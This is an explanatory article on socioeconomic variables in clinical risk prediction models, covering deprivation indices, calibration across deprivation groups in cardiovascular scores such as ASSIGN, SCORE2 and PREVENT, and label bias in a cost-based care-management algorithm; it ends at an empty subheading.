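# Socioeconomic variables in clinical prediction models: confounding by access to care, and subgroup monitoring for fairness

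## Clinical prediction models and the measures of social position they use

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained algorithm that estimates the probability of a health outcome from a patient's data. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, and prognostic models estimate the chance that one will develop. The *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* counts any combination of two or more predictors as a model if it is used to estimate an individual's probability. Most predictors come from the patient's history, examination and test results. Some models also include socioeconomic variables, which are measures of social position such as income, education, insurance type or neighbourhood poverty.

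Developers add measures of social position to clinical prediction models because health follows social position closely. In Scotland in 2019–2021, men in the most deprived tenth of areas could expect 26 fewer years of healthy life than men in the least deprived tenth, according to *Deprivation*, a guide from ScotPHO, the country's public health observatory. But social position also affects who sees a doctor and whose illness is recorded, and models learn from those records.

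### From patient data to treatment

The simplest model is a points score. A clinician gives the patient so many points for age and so many for smoking, adds them up and reads the risk off a chart. Behind the points there is usually a regression, an equation whose weights statisticians have fitted to the records of past patients. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual form is logistic regression:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

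Each x is a predictor and each b is its weight. A positive weight means that a higher value of the predictor goes with a higher risk. The points are the weights rounded to whole numbers. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that bring the predicted risks as close as possible to the labels. A label is the outcome recorded for a past patient, which may differ from what actually happened to that patient.

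Machine-learning models replace the single weighted sum with a more flexible method, such as averaging several hundred decision trees. They learn patterns directly from data, often without any prior assumption about their shape, according to the *Protocol for a systematic review on the methodological and reporting quality*, and they can use far more variables than a person could add up. Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, trained such models to predict death and readmission from the records of a Boston hospital's intensive care units. The two kinds of model are not sharply distinct, and the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting standard, covers both. Both kinds produce a number between 0 and 1.

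In 2023 the American Heart Association published the PREVENT equations, which estimate the 10-year and 30-year risk of cardiovascular disease for US adults aged 30 to 79 who have not had it. For a hypothetical 61-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 134/78 and no diabetes or kidney disease, a doctor enters eleven items, including age, sex, cholesterol, body mass index, kidney function, smoking and current medication. The doctor can also enter a urine test, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and her ZIP code, which is used to find a deprivation score for the area where she lives.

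Suppose the calculator returns a ten-year risk of 8%, meaning that about 8 of 100 people with her risk factors would develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. To decide on treatment, the doctor needs a threshold, the risk score above which clinicians flag a patient for action. For mildly raised blood pressure like hers, the 2025 US guideline sets the threshold at 7.5%, so it recommends that she start medication now. If her risk were 7%, it would recommend three to six months of lifestyle changes first, and medication only if her blood pressure stayed at or above 130 systolic or 80 diastolic. Cholesterol treatment uses a different equation and different thresholds. The 2026 guideline recommends a statin from a ten-year risk of 5%, and a high-intensity statin from 10%.

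Small differences in predicted risk can change treatment for patients near a threshold. If the equations estimated a patient's risk at 7.3% without her ZIP code and 7.7% with it, and the treatment threshold lay between the two, she would be prescribed medication only if her ZIP code were included.

### Measures of social position

Moss, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures*, described individuals by household income, poverty, schooling, unemployment, blue-collar work and home ownership, using census survey data on about 3.5 million US adults. Hospitals seldom hold any of these data. Yang and colleagues note that the social information available to researchers in US health records is typically limited to insurance type, preferred language, smoking and alcohol use. Patients asked about their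 income may refuse to answer or overstate it.

Models often use insurance type as a rough proxy for income. Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes, is a fair sign of poverty, but Medicare covers nearly everyone over 65, rich or poor, and people of working age can lose their cover along with their job. Many models don't include even insurance type. Tan, Hatef and colleagues (2020), in *Including Social and Behavioral Determinants in Predictive Models*, cite a review of 106 studies of models built on health records. Of these, 36 used some social or behavioural variable, and in 19 of the 36 the only social variable was race or ethnicity. Insurers have bought household and financial data from credit agencies, and one company also mines records of evictions and liens. Outsiders can rarely check such commercial models because their makers keep them private.

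When nobody has recorded a patient's income, analysts usually fall back on the address. A deprivation index is a score for a small area, built from census-type data, which they then assign to everyone who lives there. The British Townsend score is the easiest to follow. UK LLC's *Understanding* (2025), a guide for users of linked research data, gives the recipe for the 2021 version, which covers some 189,000 small areas in England and Wales. It starts from four percentages for each area: unemployment, overcrowded households, households without a car or van, and households that do not own their home. Unemployment and overcrowding have lopsided distributions, so the makers take their logarithms. Then they turn every variable into a z-score:

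z = (area's value − mean of all areas) / standard deviation

The Townsend score is the sum of the four z-scores. Standardisation, the conversion to z-scores, puts all the inputs on one scale, so that none outweighs the rest merely because of its units.

Other indices differ mainly in their components and weights. The Social Deprivation Index, which PREVENT uses, has seven components: poverty, short schooling, single parenthood, renting, overcrowding, lack of a car and non-employment. The Robert Graham Center's *Social deprivation index (SDI)* describes how its developers started with 14 candidate measures and ran a factor analysis, which looks for a common factor behind correlated variables. They kept the measures that correlated strongly with that factor and weighted them accordingly. The Scottish Index of Multiple Deprivation (SIMD) ranks 6,976 areas on 34 indicators, most of them from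 administrative records, with fixed weights: 28% each for income and employment, 14% each for education and health, and the remainder for access to services, crime and housing. Scotland's heart-risk score, ASSIGN, uses SIMD as an input. SIMD's health component is a problem in this use because the model is then partly predicting illness from a measure that already includes it.

All of these measures describe places, and the people in a place differ. In *How well do area-based deprivation indices identify income- and employment-deprived individuals*, McCartney, Hoggett and colleagues (2023) counted where people on income-related benefits live. The most deprived fifth of areas held 45% of them in Scotland, 43% in England and 38% in Wales, so a programme aimed at those areas would miss more than half. In the United States, Moss and colleagues split both households and census tracts (areas of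 a few thousand people) at the national median income. The tract misclassified 38% of adults, compared with about half expected by chance. Of all adults, 21% had low incomes but lived in better-off tracts, and 17% had higher incomes but lived in poorer tracts. The comparison is a little harsh, because it counts someone just below the median as an error when the tract is just above it, but the tract is clearly a weak guide to household income.

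Because of this mismatch, a model that uses only area income will tend to underestimate risk for poor people in comfortable districts and overestimate it for comfortable people in poor ones. In the same data, the odds of dying over seven years were 0.32 times as high for people with above-median household income as for other people. For people in above-median tracts the ratio was 0.78, a much smaller difference. Neither figure is adjusted for age, and retired people have both lower incomes and higher death rates, so the individual ratio probably exaggerates the effect of income itself.

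Smaller areas help, up to a point. In 2001, when Scottish analysts used larger postcode sectors, the most deprived fifth held only 34% of income-deprived households. But surveys of very small areas are noisy, and an index becomes outdated as areas change. The SIMD dates from 2020, and the Scottish Government (2025) planned its successor for the end of 2026. An indicator can also mean different things in different places. Lacking a car may cut a rural family off from its doctor, while in a dense city it may only mean that the buses are good (University of Michigan School of Public Health, *How measures of community need misread rural and urban areas*).

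Area indices are still useful because neighbourhoods affect health in their own right, through transport, housing and air quality, and those effects should be measured at the area level. But reading an area's score as a fact about a resident is an error. The UK government's guidance, *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025), states that its index is not suitable for targeting individuals.

### The dispute over the Area Deprivation Index

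The Area Deprivation Index (ADI), the best-known American index, also has a problem in how it is calculated. It combines 17 census measures of income, education, employment and housing. Gopal Singh devised it in 2003, and the University of Wisconsin publishes the current version on its Neighborhood Atlas website for block groups of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. More than 2,500 papers have used the ADI, according to the Center for Health Disparities Research's *About the Neighborhood Atlas and Area Deprivation Index (ADI)*.

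Singh's weights were meant for standardised variables, but Petterson (2023) showed in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index* that the Atlas applies them to raw ones. For an area at the cut-off for the most deprived 15% on every measure, the median home value of $96,800, multiplied by its weight of −0.0688, contributes about −6,660 to the score. The median income of $36,854 contributes about −3,601, while the poverty rate, entered as 0.21 with a weight of 0.0977, contributes 0.02. Home value and income make up 98.8% of the total, and the thirteen measures not expressed in dollars together make up less than 0.01%.

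Petterson's unstandardised version had a correlation above 0.9999 with the published rankings, compared with only 0.72 for the standardised version. The published ranking correlates much more strongly with home values (−0.98) than with income (−0.77). As a result, nearly all of Washington, DC falls in the three least deprived tenths of the country. In New York, Edward Hannan and colleagues found that downstate areas with high poverty and unemployment but costly homes ranked as barely deprived, according to the University at Albany's *Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed*.

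In 2023 the index's makers defended it as the most scientifically validated tool of its kind, citing nearly 1,500 independent publications that link it to health outcomes. The Center for Health Disparities Research summarises this case in *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool*. These links don't answer the objection, because house prices track health too, so an index made mostly of house prices would also have produced hundreds of significant associations. The critics have an interest of their own, since Petterson helped to devise the rival Social Deprivation Index, but their calculation uses public data and anyone can repeat it.

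It is less clear how much the flaw affects prediction. Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026), in *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, built a corrected index with standardised inputs and updated weights and cut-offs. It differed from the Atlas version by 20 percentile points or more in 26% of block groups. The corrected index explained more of the variation in life expectancy only in tracts where the two indices differed by 20 points or more, and there by just 6 to 7 percentage points. A model that uses the Atlas index may therefore look nearly as accurate overall while misclassifying poor tenants in expensive cities as well off. The US agency that runs Medicare has since replaced the index with a standardised one for payment adjustments, according to the University of Michigan School of Public Health, though many health departments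 and researchers still use the Atlas version.

### Measuring how well a model works

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, or C-statistic, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the outcome a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

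Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates, so about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% should go on to have the outcome. A model can rank patients very well (high discrimination) and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged, but a patient whose risk was correctly predicted as 10% now scores 5% and falls below the 7.5% threshold for blood pressure treatment. Researchers report discrimination more often than calibration, even though poor calibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment (*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, 2024).

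A threshold also makes it possible to count a model's mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the outcome, and the model flags 80 of them and 90 of the other 900, it misses 20 patients who have the outcome and wrongly flags 90 who don't.

| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model did not flag (20 of 100, or 20%). The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom it did flag (90 of 900, or 10%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome (80 of 170, or 47%). More than half of the flagged patients do not have the outcome, even though the false positive rate is only 10%, because patients without the outcome outnumber those with it nine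 to one. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 20 missed patients but also produce more false positives. Accuracy is a poor summary of the model's performance because the model classifies 890 patients correctly, while one that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly.

These figures describe all 1,000 patients together. If most of the 20 missed patients lived in the poorest neighbourhoods, the overall rate of 20% would not show it. Anyone who builds or buys such a model therefore needs to know when it should include a socioeconomic variable and how to check which patients it performs poorly for.

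## How much socioeconomic variables improve prediction

Heart-risk scores are useful for judging how much a socioeconomic variable improves prediction, because some include deprivation and others don't. Scotland's ASSIGN, launched in 2006, was the first in the world to include it, according to *What is ASSIGN?*, Right Decision Service's guide to the official calculator. Its developers fitted it to data from about 13,000 Scots who joined health studies between 1984 and 1995. British doctors also use QRISK, which its developers built from general-practice records. Like ASSIGN, it uses a deprivation index based on the patient's postcode, according to the review *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*.

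The European score, SCORE2, has no deprivation term. Its developers pooled cohorts from many countries, and Kimenai and Shah (2024) note in *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores* that these countries have no uniform measure of deprivation. In the United States, the 2013 Pooled Cohort Equations also had no deprivation term, but PREVENT includes an optional one.

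### Calibration across deprivation groups in Scotland

Kimenai, Pirondini and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic Deprivation*, ran ASSIGN, SCORE2 and the Pooled Cohort Equations on the same 15,506 participants in Generation Scotland, a family-based health study that recruited between 2006 and 2011. All were aged 30 or over and had no cardiovascular disease. The researchers identified later events from national hospital and death records up to August 2021, and grouped participants by the SIMD score of their home postcode. Of those with a score, 1,808 lived in the most deprived fifth of areas in Scotland, 4,708 in the least deprived fifth and 8,119 in between.

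None of the scores initially predicted risk accurately. ASSIGN, which dates from a time when heart disease was far more common, predicted about twice the observed risk. The researchers therefore recalibrated each score by keeping its weights and replacing its baseline with the value from Generation Scotland. The baseline is the ten-year chance that a person with average characteristics stays free of an event. They recalibrated for the whole cohort rather than by group, so the recalibration could not hide a gap between deprivation groups.

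The table gives the average ten-year risk that each recalibrated score predicted, followed by the risk observed.

| | Most deprived | Middle | Least deprived |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE2 | 4.63% / 6.43% | 4.72% / 4.56% | 4.72% / 3.97% |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 4.66% / 6.69% | 4.88% / 4.73% | 4.85% / 4.22% |
| ASSIGN | 8.39% / 9.13% | 6.92% / 6.75% | 6.45% / 6.21% |

SCORE2 predicted almost the same average risk for the most and least deprived people. The most deprived were younger, which lowers predicted risk, but 30.1% of them smoked, against 8.5% of the least deprived, and twice as many had diabetes. These differences roughly cancelled out in SCORE2's predictions but not in the recorded events. The most deprived group had 39% more events than SCORE2 predicted, while SCORE2's prediction for the least deprived was 19% too high. The Pooled Cohort Equations had errors of similar size in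 the same directions. All four errors were statistically significant.

ASSIGN showed no significant gap in any group. It still predicted 0.7 percentage points too little for the most deprived, and a group of 1,808 people is small enough for a modest real gap to pass as chance. (The observed risks differ from row to row because each score predicts its own set of events. ASSIGN's is the widest and takes in hospital stays for coronary disease and procedures such as bypass surgery.)

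The deprivation term may not explain the whole difference, because ASSIGN had other advantages on Scottish data. It is a Scottish score, it counts cigarettes per day and it includes family history. To test deprivation more directly, Kimenai and colleagues also refitted all three scores to Generation Scotland, each with its original predictors plus the deprivation index. In men, the index contributed significantly in all three scores, with hazard ratios of about 1.15 to 1.18. (A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events occur, and 1 means no difference.) In women, the association was in the same direction, but the confidence interval included 1. ASSIGN, however, gives deprivation a larger weight in women than in men, and the researchers do not resolve this discrepancy.

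The true gap may be wider than the measured one, since people in deprived areas were less likely to take part when invited. The participants were also mostly white, so the figures may not apply to other ethnic groups. The pattern does not seem limited to Scotland. Kimenai and Shah cite a Dutch study in which Kist and colleagues found that SCORE2 performed worse among the most deprived. Kimenai and colleagues also cite an American study in which adding income and education to the older Framingham score removed its bias against deprived people.

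### What the gap means for a statin prescription

In Scotland, an ASSIGN score of 10% or more counts as high risk, and doctors should then offer advice, support and treatment, which may include a statin, according to Right Decision Service's *Treatment and support*. The threshold used to be 20%. In *Cardiovascular (CVD) Risk Assessment*, Smith (2025), Scotland's chief medical officer, explained to doctors that the recalibrated ASSIGN 2.0 gives lower risks than the old version, and that keeping the 20% threshold would have identified 551,408 fewer people as high-risk. The 10% threshold also matches the one that NICE, the English guideline body, applies to QRISK, according to the web page for the Scottish guideline, SIGN's *Risk estimation and the prevention of cardiovascular disease* (2017).

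Suppose Scottish doctors used the recalibrated SCORE2 with the same 10% threshold. In the most deprived group, 1.39 times as many people had an event as SCORE2 predicted. If that ratio holds at every level of risk, which is only an approximation, a person in this group has a true risk of 10% when SCORE2 predicts 7.2%. People with predictions between 7.2% and 10% would not be offered treatment, although their true risk is above the threshold. In the least deprived group the ratio is 0.84, so a true risk of 10% corresponds to a prediction of 11.9%. People in that group with predictions between 10% and 11.9% would be offered treatment, although their true risk is below the threshold.

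Suppose 1,000 people from the most deprived areas have a predicted risk of 8%, and 1,000 from the least deprived areas have a predicted risk of 11%. Doctors would offer statins only to the second group, yet about 111 people in the first group would have an event within ten years, compared with about 93 in the second. If statins prevented a quarter of events (a round figure for illustration), treating the first group would prevent about 28 events, and treating the second would prevent about 23.

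ASSIGN's published equation shows how a deprivation term changes this for one patient. For men, version 2.0 is:

risk = 1 − 0.9130^exp(A)

A is the man's weighted sum of risk factors minus the sum for the average man in the data, and 0.9130 is the average man's chance of staying free of cardiovascular disease for ten years. Consider a 61-year-old non-smoker without diabetes or a family history of heart disease, whose total cholesterol is 5.5 mmol/L, HDL cholesterol 1.3 mmol/L and systolic blood pressure 140 mmHg. If his area has a SIMD score of 5, well inside the least deprived fifth, the equation gives a ten-year risk of 8.4%. If the score is 45, well inside the most deprived fifth, the risk is 10.6%, and his doctor should offer treatment. The 40-point difference adds 0.25 to A (0.06296 for every ten points), as much as being 4.4 years older or smoking about 13 cigarettes a day.

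Right Decision Service's *Disclaimer and limitations* advises doctors not to rule out a statin for a patient who scores below the 10% threshold if individual factors suggest that the score underestimates the patient's risk.

A risk score that includes deprivation can still go out of date. Welsh, Kimenai and Woodward (2025) tested the original ASSIGN on members of UK Biobank, a large volunteer cohort, who lived outside Scotland. It predicted a median ten-year risk of 10.6% for women and 15.1% for men, while the observed risks were 6% and 11.4%. In version 2.0 they updated the baseline and the averages but kept every weight, including the one for deprivation, which is based on postcode, because re-estimating the weights improved the score only modestly.

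### Studies that found little gain

Most American studies have found that social variables add little to prediction. In PREVENT, adding all three optional items (the urine test, the blood sugar measure and the deprivation index) raised the C-statistic by 0.004 in women and 0.005 in men.

The largest test since then, *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), used the records of 554,675 adults aged 30 to 79 from several US health systems. It compared the published equations with two versions whose weights were re-estimated on these records, one with social predictors and one without. The social predictors barely changed discrimination or calibration in any subgroup, and the small changes went in both directions. The researchers conclude that PREVENT is fair as it stands, but their figures leave some doubt. At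 the 25th percentile of predicted risk, 0.7% of privately insured people had an event, against 1.5% of publicly insured people. If the researchers ranked each group separately, people at the same percentile may not have had the same predicted risk, but a twofold difference needs more explanation than the conference abstract gives.

In *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults*, Gauen, Petito and colleagues applied PREVENT with and without the deprivation index to 161,202 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, an insurer and health-care provider. The members were aged 30 to 39 and free of cardiovascular disease in 2008 or 2009, and 0.7% had an event within ten years. Because PREVENT leaves out race, the researchers wanted to know whether the index would make its predictions equally accurate across racial and ethnic groups.

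It did not. The C-statistic ranged from 0.68 to 0.72 across the four groups without the index and from 0.68 to 0.73 with it. Calibration, which they measured as predicted risk divided by observed risk, changed as follows:

| | Without the index | With the index |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Hispanic | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| White | 0.96 | 0.92 |

PREVENT predicted only about half the events that Black members had. Adding the deprivation index closed almost none of that gap and slightly worsened calibration in the other three groups. The index may have helped so little because it scored Black and Hispanic members similarly. About the same share of each group lived in the most deprived tenth of areas (13.0% and 12.8%), but 1.4% of Black members had an event, about twice the rate in the other groups.

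The Kaiser result is weaker evidence on the Scottish question. Gauen and colleagues compared racial groups and did not report calibration by level of deprivation, so their figures would not show a gap like SCORE2's or whether the index narrowed it. Their members were also unusually secure, with 91% commercially insured. The researchers excluded about three quarters of members aged 20 to 39, mostly because a cholesterol, kidney or blood pressure reading was missing or out of range.

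At the opposite end of the social scale, Downie, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, followed 1,998 Black and white adults aged 30 to 64 in Baltimore, of whom 39% had household incomes below 125% of the federal poverty level and 48% smoked. Poverty, schooling, home ownership and employment were each associated with cardiovascular death after adjustment for age and sex. After adjustment for PREVENT risk, only unemployment was, with a hazard ratio of 3.39. Yet adding unemployment to PREVENT raised the C-statistic only from 0.76 to 0.79, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.12).

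Downie and colleagues also report a net reclassification improvement of 0.73. Among people who died of cardiovascular disease, this measure takes the share whose predicted risk went up minus the share whose risk went down. It does the reverse for everyone else, then adds the two results. Any change counts, however small, so a high value does not mean that predictions changed much. Adding a yes-or-no variable for unemployment raises the predicted risk of every unemployed person and lowers that of every employed person, so the 0.73 mostly reflects how many people were unemployed among those who died and those who did not. Of the 53 people who died, 40 were unemployed and 13 employed, which contributes (40 − 13) / 53, or 0.51. The other 0.22 comes from the people who did not die, most of whom had jobs.

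Nearly half of the unemployed people in this cohort gave disability or ill health as the reason, so unemployment probably reflects both social position and illness that PREVENT's predictors miss. With only 53 deaths, the study could not separate the two. The researchers also could not test calibration, because they had data on deaths but not on non-fatal events.

Social variables also added little to discrimination in a biracial cohort of 11,638 Americans. According to HealthDay's *Risk Prediction Equations for Atherosclerotic CVD Perform Similarly by Race*, the C-statistic was 0.72 with them and 0.71 without them for Black women, 0.77 and 0.76 for white women, and 0.68 either way for Black men and white men. A few results are more favourable. Downie and colleagues cite a study of several diverse cohorts in which individual social data modestly improved calibration even when PREVENT already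 included the deprivation index.

### Diabetes and hospital readmission

The results outside heart disease are no more encouraging. *Machine Learning with Social Determinants of Health for Cross-Sectional Diabetes Classification* (Kung, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) used a US telephone survey of 179,752 adults aged 35 or over to predict who already had a diabetes diagnosis. Nine questions on matters such as food insecurity, loneliness, transport and unpaid bills gave a C-statistic of 0.60 on their own, compared with 0.65 for age and sex alone. Removing these questions from a model that also included demographic data, health behaviours and financial access to care lowered the C-statistic from 0.7429 to 0.7416.

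They also calculated net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts a penalty for false positives that depends on the threshold. The social questions added the equivalent of fewer than three true positives per thousand people screened at every threshold. The pattern was the same when the researchers applied the unchanged models to 161,092 people in the next year's survey. In contrast, adding information on health care use and other illnesses raised the C-statistic from 0.743 to 0.811, though some of these may be consequences of the diabetes diagnosis.

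Adding the social questions didn't improve calibration either. The model still underpredicted diabetes among people who had not finished high school, so including social variables doesn't necessarily correct the error in a disadvantaged group.

*Assessing the impact of social determinants of health on predictive models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether social variables improve prediction of hospital readmission. Social circumstances might be expected to matter most for this outcome, since patients who go home to poor housing or have nobody to help them may well come back. The study covered 19,941 admissions to a New York academic hospital, 15.1% of which led to an avoidable readmission or death within 30 days. Its baseline was the Simplified HOSPITAL score, which gives points for low haemoglobin or sodium, discharge from a cancer service, an emergency admission, a long stay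 and earlier admissions. Adding insurance type, race, language, marital status and neighbourhood measures such as income, unemployment and crime changed the C-statistic for all patients together from 0.66 to 0.67, which was not a significant difference.

The C statistic rose a little more in three subgroups. It rose from 0.70 to 0.73 among Medicaid patients and among obese patients, and from 0.66 to 0.68 among people aged 65 or over. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients have fewer means of making up for bad conditions at home, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They fitted separate models in each subgroup, tried three sets of added variables in each and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The 0.73 for Medicaid patients has a confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.78, which includes the original 0.70. Calibration remained poor in all three subgroups.

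Gains in some other studies are small enough to be noise. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure*, predicted readmission or death in two types of heart failure. Social data raised the C-statistic from 0.586 to 0.603 in one type and from 0.637 to 0.641 in the other, but the researchers calculated no confidence intervals. The first type had only 1,417 patients. For them, adding social information from doctors' notes lowered the C-statistic to 0.581, and adding 968 county-level predictors then raised it to 0.603. Financial constraint ranked among the three most important predictors in both models. A high ranking means that a model uses a variable heavily, but the model might predict about as well without it because other variables could take its place.

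### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Kimenai and colleagues compared predicted with observed risk within deprivation groups, while most of the other studies rest mainly on the overall C-statistic, which is barely affected by a gap like the Scottish one. In the Scottish data, the group sizes and observed risks for SCORE2's outcome imply about 116 events among the most deprived people, 370 in the middle group and 187 among the least deprived. If one person who has an event and one who doesn't are picked at random, the person with the event comes from the more deprived group in 33% of pairs and from the less deprived group in 25%, and both come from the same group in 42%. Counting the ties as half gives a C-statistic of 0.54 for deprivation group alone, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

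Adding deprivation to a score that already contains age and smoking changes the ranking little. Two people in the same deprivation group keep their order, and two people in different groups swap places only if their predicted risks were already close. Age affects predicted risk much more: in ASSIGN, being twenty years older roughly triples a man's hazard, while having a SIMD score of 45 rather than 5 raises it by 29%. SCORE2 could therefore rank Scots well, as Kimenai and colleagues found it did, and still underestimate risk by more than a quarter in the most deprived group.

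The same arithmetic explains how a variable can be firmly associated with a disease but do little to distinguish patients who have it from those who don't. In the diabetes survey, people who received food assistance had 1.34 times the odds of diabetes after adjustment. If 10% of people without diabetes receive it, that ratio implies that about 13% of people with diabetes do. Food assistance alone would then give a C-statistic of about 0.515. Similarly, in *Including educational status may improve cardiovascular risk calculations such as SCORE2*, adding education to SCORE2 improved the statistical fit for predicting plaque in the neck arteries but did not significantly change the AUC.

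Overlap between predictors explains another part of the disagreement. Poverty damages the heart partly through smoking, high blood pressure and diabetes, so a model that includes these already captures much of what a social variable could add. This fits the Baltimore cohort, where three of the four social variables lost their significance after the researchers adjusted for PREVENT risk. It also fits a study of 90,097 patients at Duke University's health system, in which neighbourhood socioeconomic status was associated with hospital stays, heart attacks and strokes but did not improve predictions from the medical record, according to Health Exec's *Socioeconomic data contributes little to population risk assessment, study finds*. Overlap does not explain everything, because SCORE2 includes smoking and a large gap remained.

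The measured improvement also depends on whether researchers refit the model that lacks the social variable. When they refit its weights on local data, the weights of correlated predictors absorb some of the missing effect. If smokers in the data are mostly poor, for instance, the weight for smoking also picks up some of the risk that comes with poverty. Wang and colleagues refitted their comparison model. In the main Scottish comparison, SCORE2 kept weights from other populations and received only a new baseline, so the gap may reflect ill-fitting weights as well as the missing variable. The deprivation term was significant in the refitted models for men, which suggests that ill-fitting weights don't fully explain the gap.

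The studies also differ in their populations and measures. SIMD scores describe small areas, PREVENT's index covers ZIP codes, and the heart failure researchers used county data. In New York, the neighbourhood measures hardly differed between patients who were readmitted and those who weren't, with a median area income of about $104,000 for both. Zhang and colleagues also note that readmission depends on discharge planning and care coordination, which their model did not include, and that they could not see readmissions to other hospitals.

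The diabetes researchers counted anyone without a doctor's diagnosis as free of diabetes, including people whose diabetes was undetected. If poorer people with diabetes are less likely to be diagnosed, a social variable will look less predictive of diabetes than it is.

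## How access to care and clinical practice enter the data

The telephone survey that counted people with undetected diabetes as healthy had a problem common to most medical data. A diagnosis enters a patient's record only if the patient reaches a clinic, a clinician looks for the illness and someone codes it. Poverty can interrupt each of these steps, and can also change the treatment that follows and therefore the outcome. Some of the resulting distortions make poor patients look healthier than they are, and others make them look sicker.

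### Cost as a label for illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so they use algorithms to choose whom to enrol. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The researchers had its inputs, its predictions and the patients' later outcomes, which is rare for a commercial product.

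The algorithm takes in a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It is trained to predict the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for enrolment. For those above the 55th, it asked their own doctors to consider enrolling them.

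Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted cost similarly well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

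Both results hold because care for Black patients costs $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white patient. This is usually called label bias, which *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* defines as training on a biased proxy in place of the ideal target.

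To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of predicted risk.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
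| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, who still accounted for a large part of spending. The same study estimated that, without the bias, the Black share of patients put forward automatically would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. This larger figure gets more attention, but it comes from a simulation in which researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. A real model could hardly match it, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have in the year the algorithm was predicting.

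Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores.

The study compared patients by race without separating out income. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest poverty as one likely cause of the lower spending, since even insured people may lack transport, child care or time off work. The other likely cause they give is that the health system treats Black patients differently and that Black patients trust it to a different degree. A trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors found that those with Black doctors took up more preventive care, so poverty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The study establishes the mechanism but does not measure how large its effect is among poor patients. The illness counts also come from recorded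 diagnoses, so the true gap would be wider if doctors had missed more illness in Black patients.

Optum, the algorithm's manufacturer, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. New York's regulators called on Optum to stop using the algorithm or to produce evidence against the study, according to the AI Incident Database.

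Researchers still use the case to test methods for finding bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* found that the difference between Black and white high-risk patients disappeared when chronic conditions replaced cost as the label, and that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to show this. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) used a public synthetic dataset of computer-generated patients who resemble the real ones. Such studies can confirm that the label was at fault, but they can't show whether hospitals now use a corrected algorithm.

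Illness may not be the ideal label either, since choosing the sickest patients makes sense only if they benefit most from the programme. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* followed Medicaid members whom a care-management programme had contacted because of either their predicted risk or their predicted benefit. Those chosen for predicted benefit had meaningfully fewer acute care visits. The benefit group more often had a new diagnosis, an insurance denial or a new social need, while those chosen for risk tended to already use hospitals heavily. The study compared cohorts, so differences between the patients may account for some of the result.

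### Illness that nobody tested for

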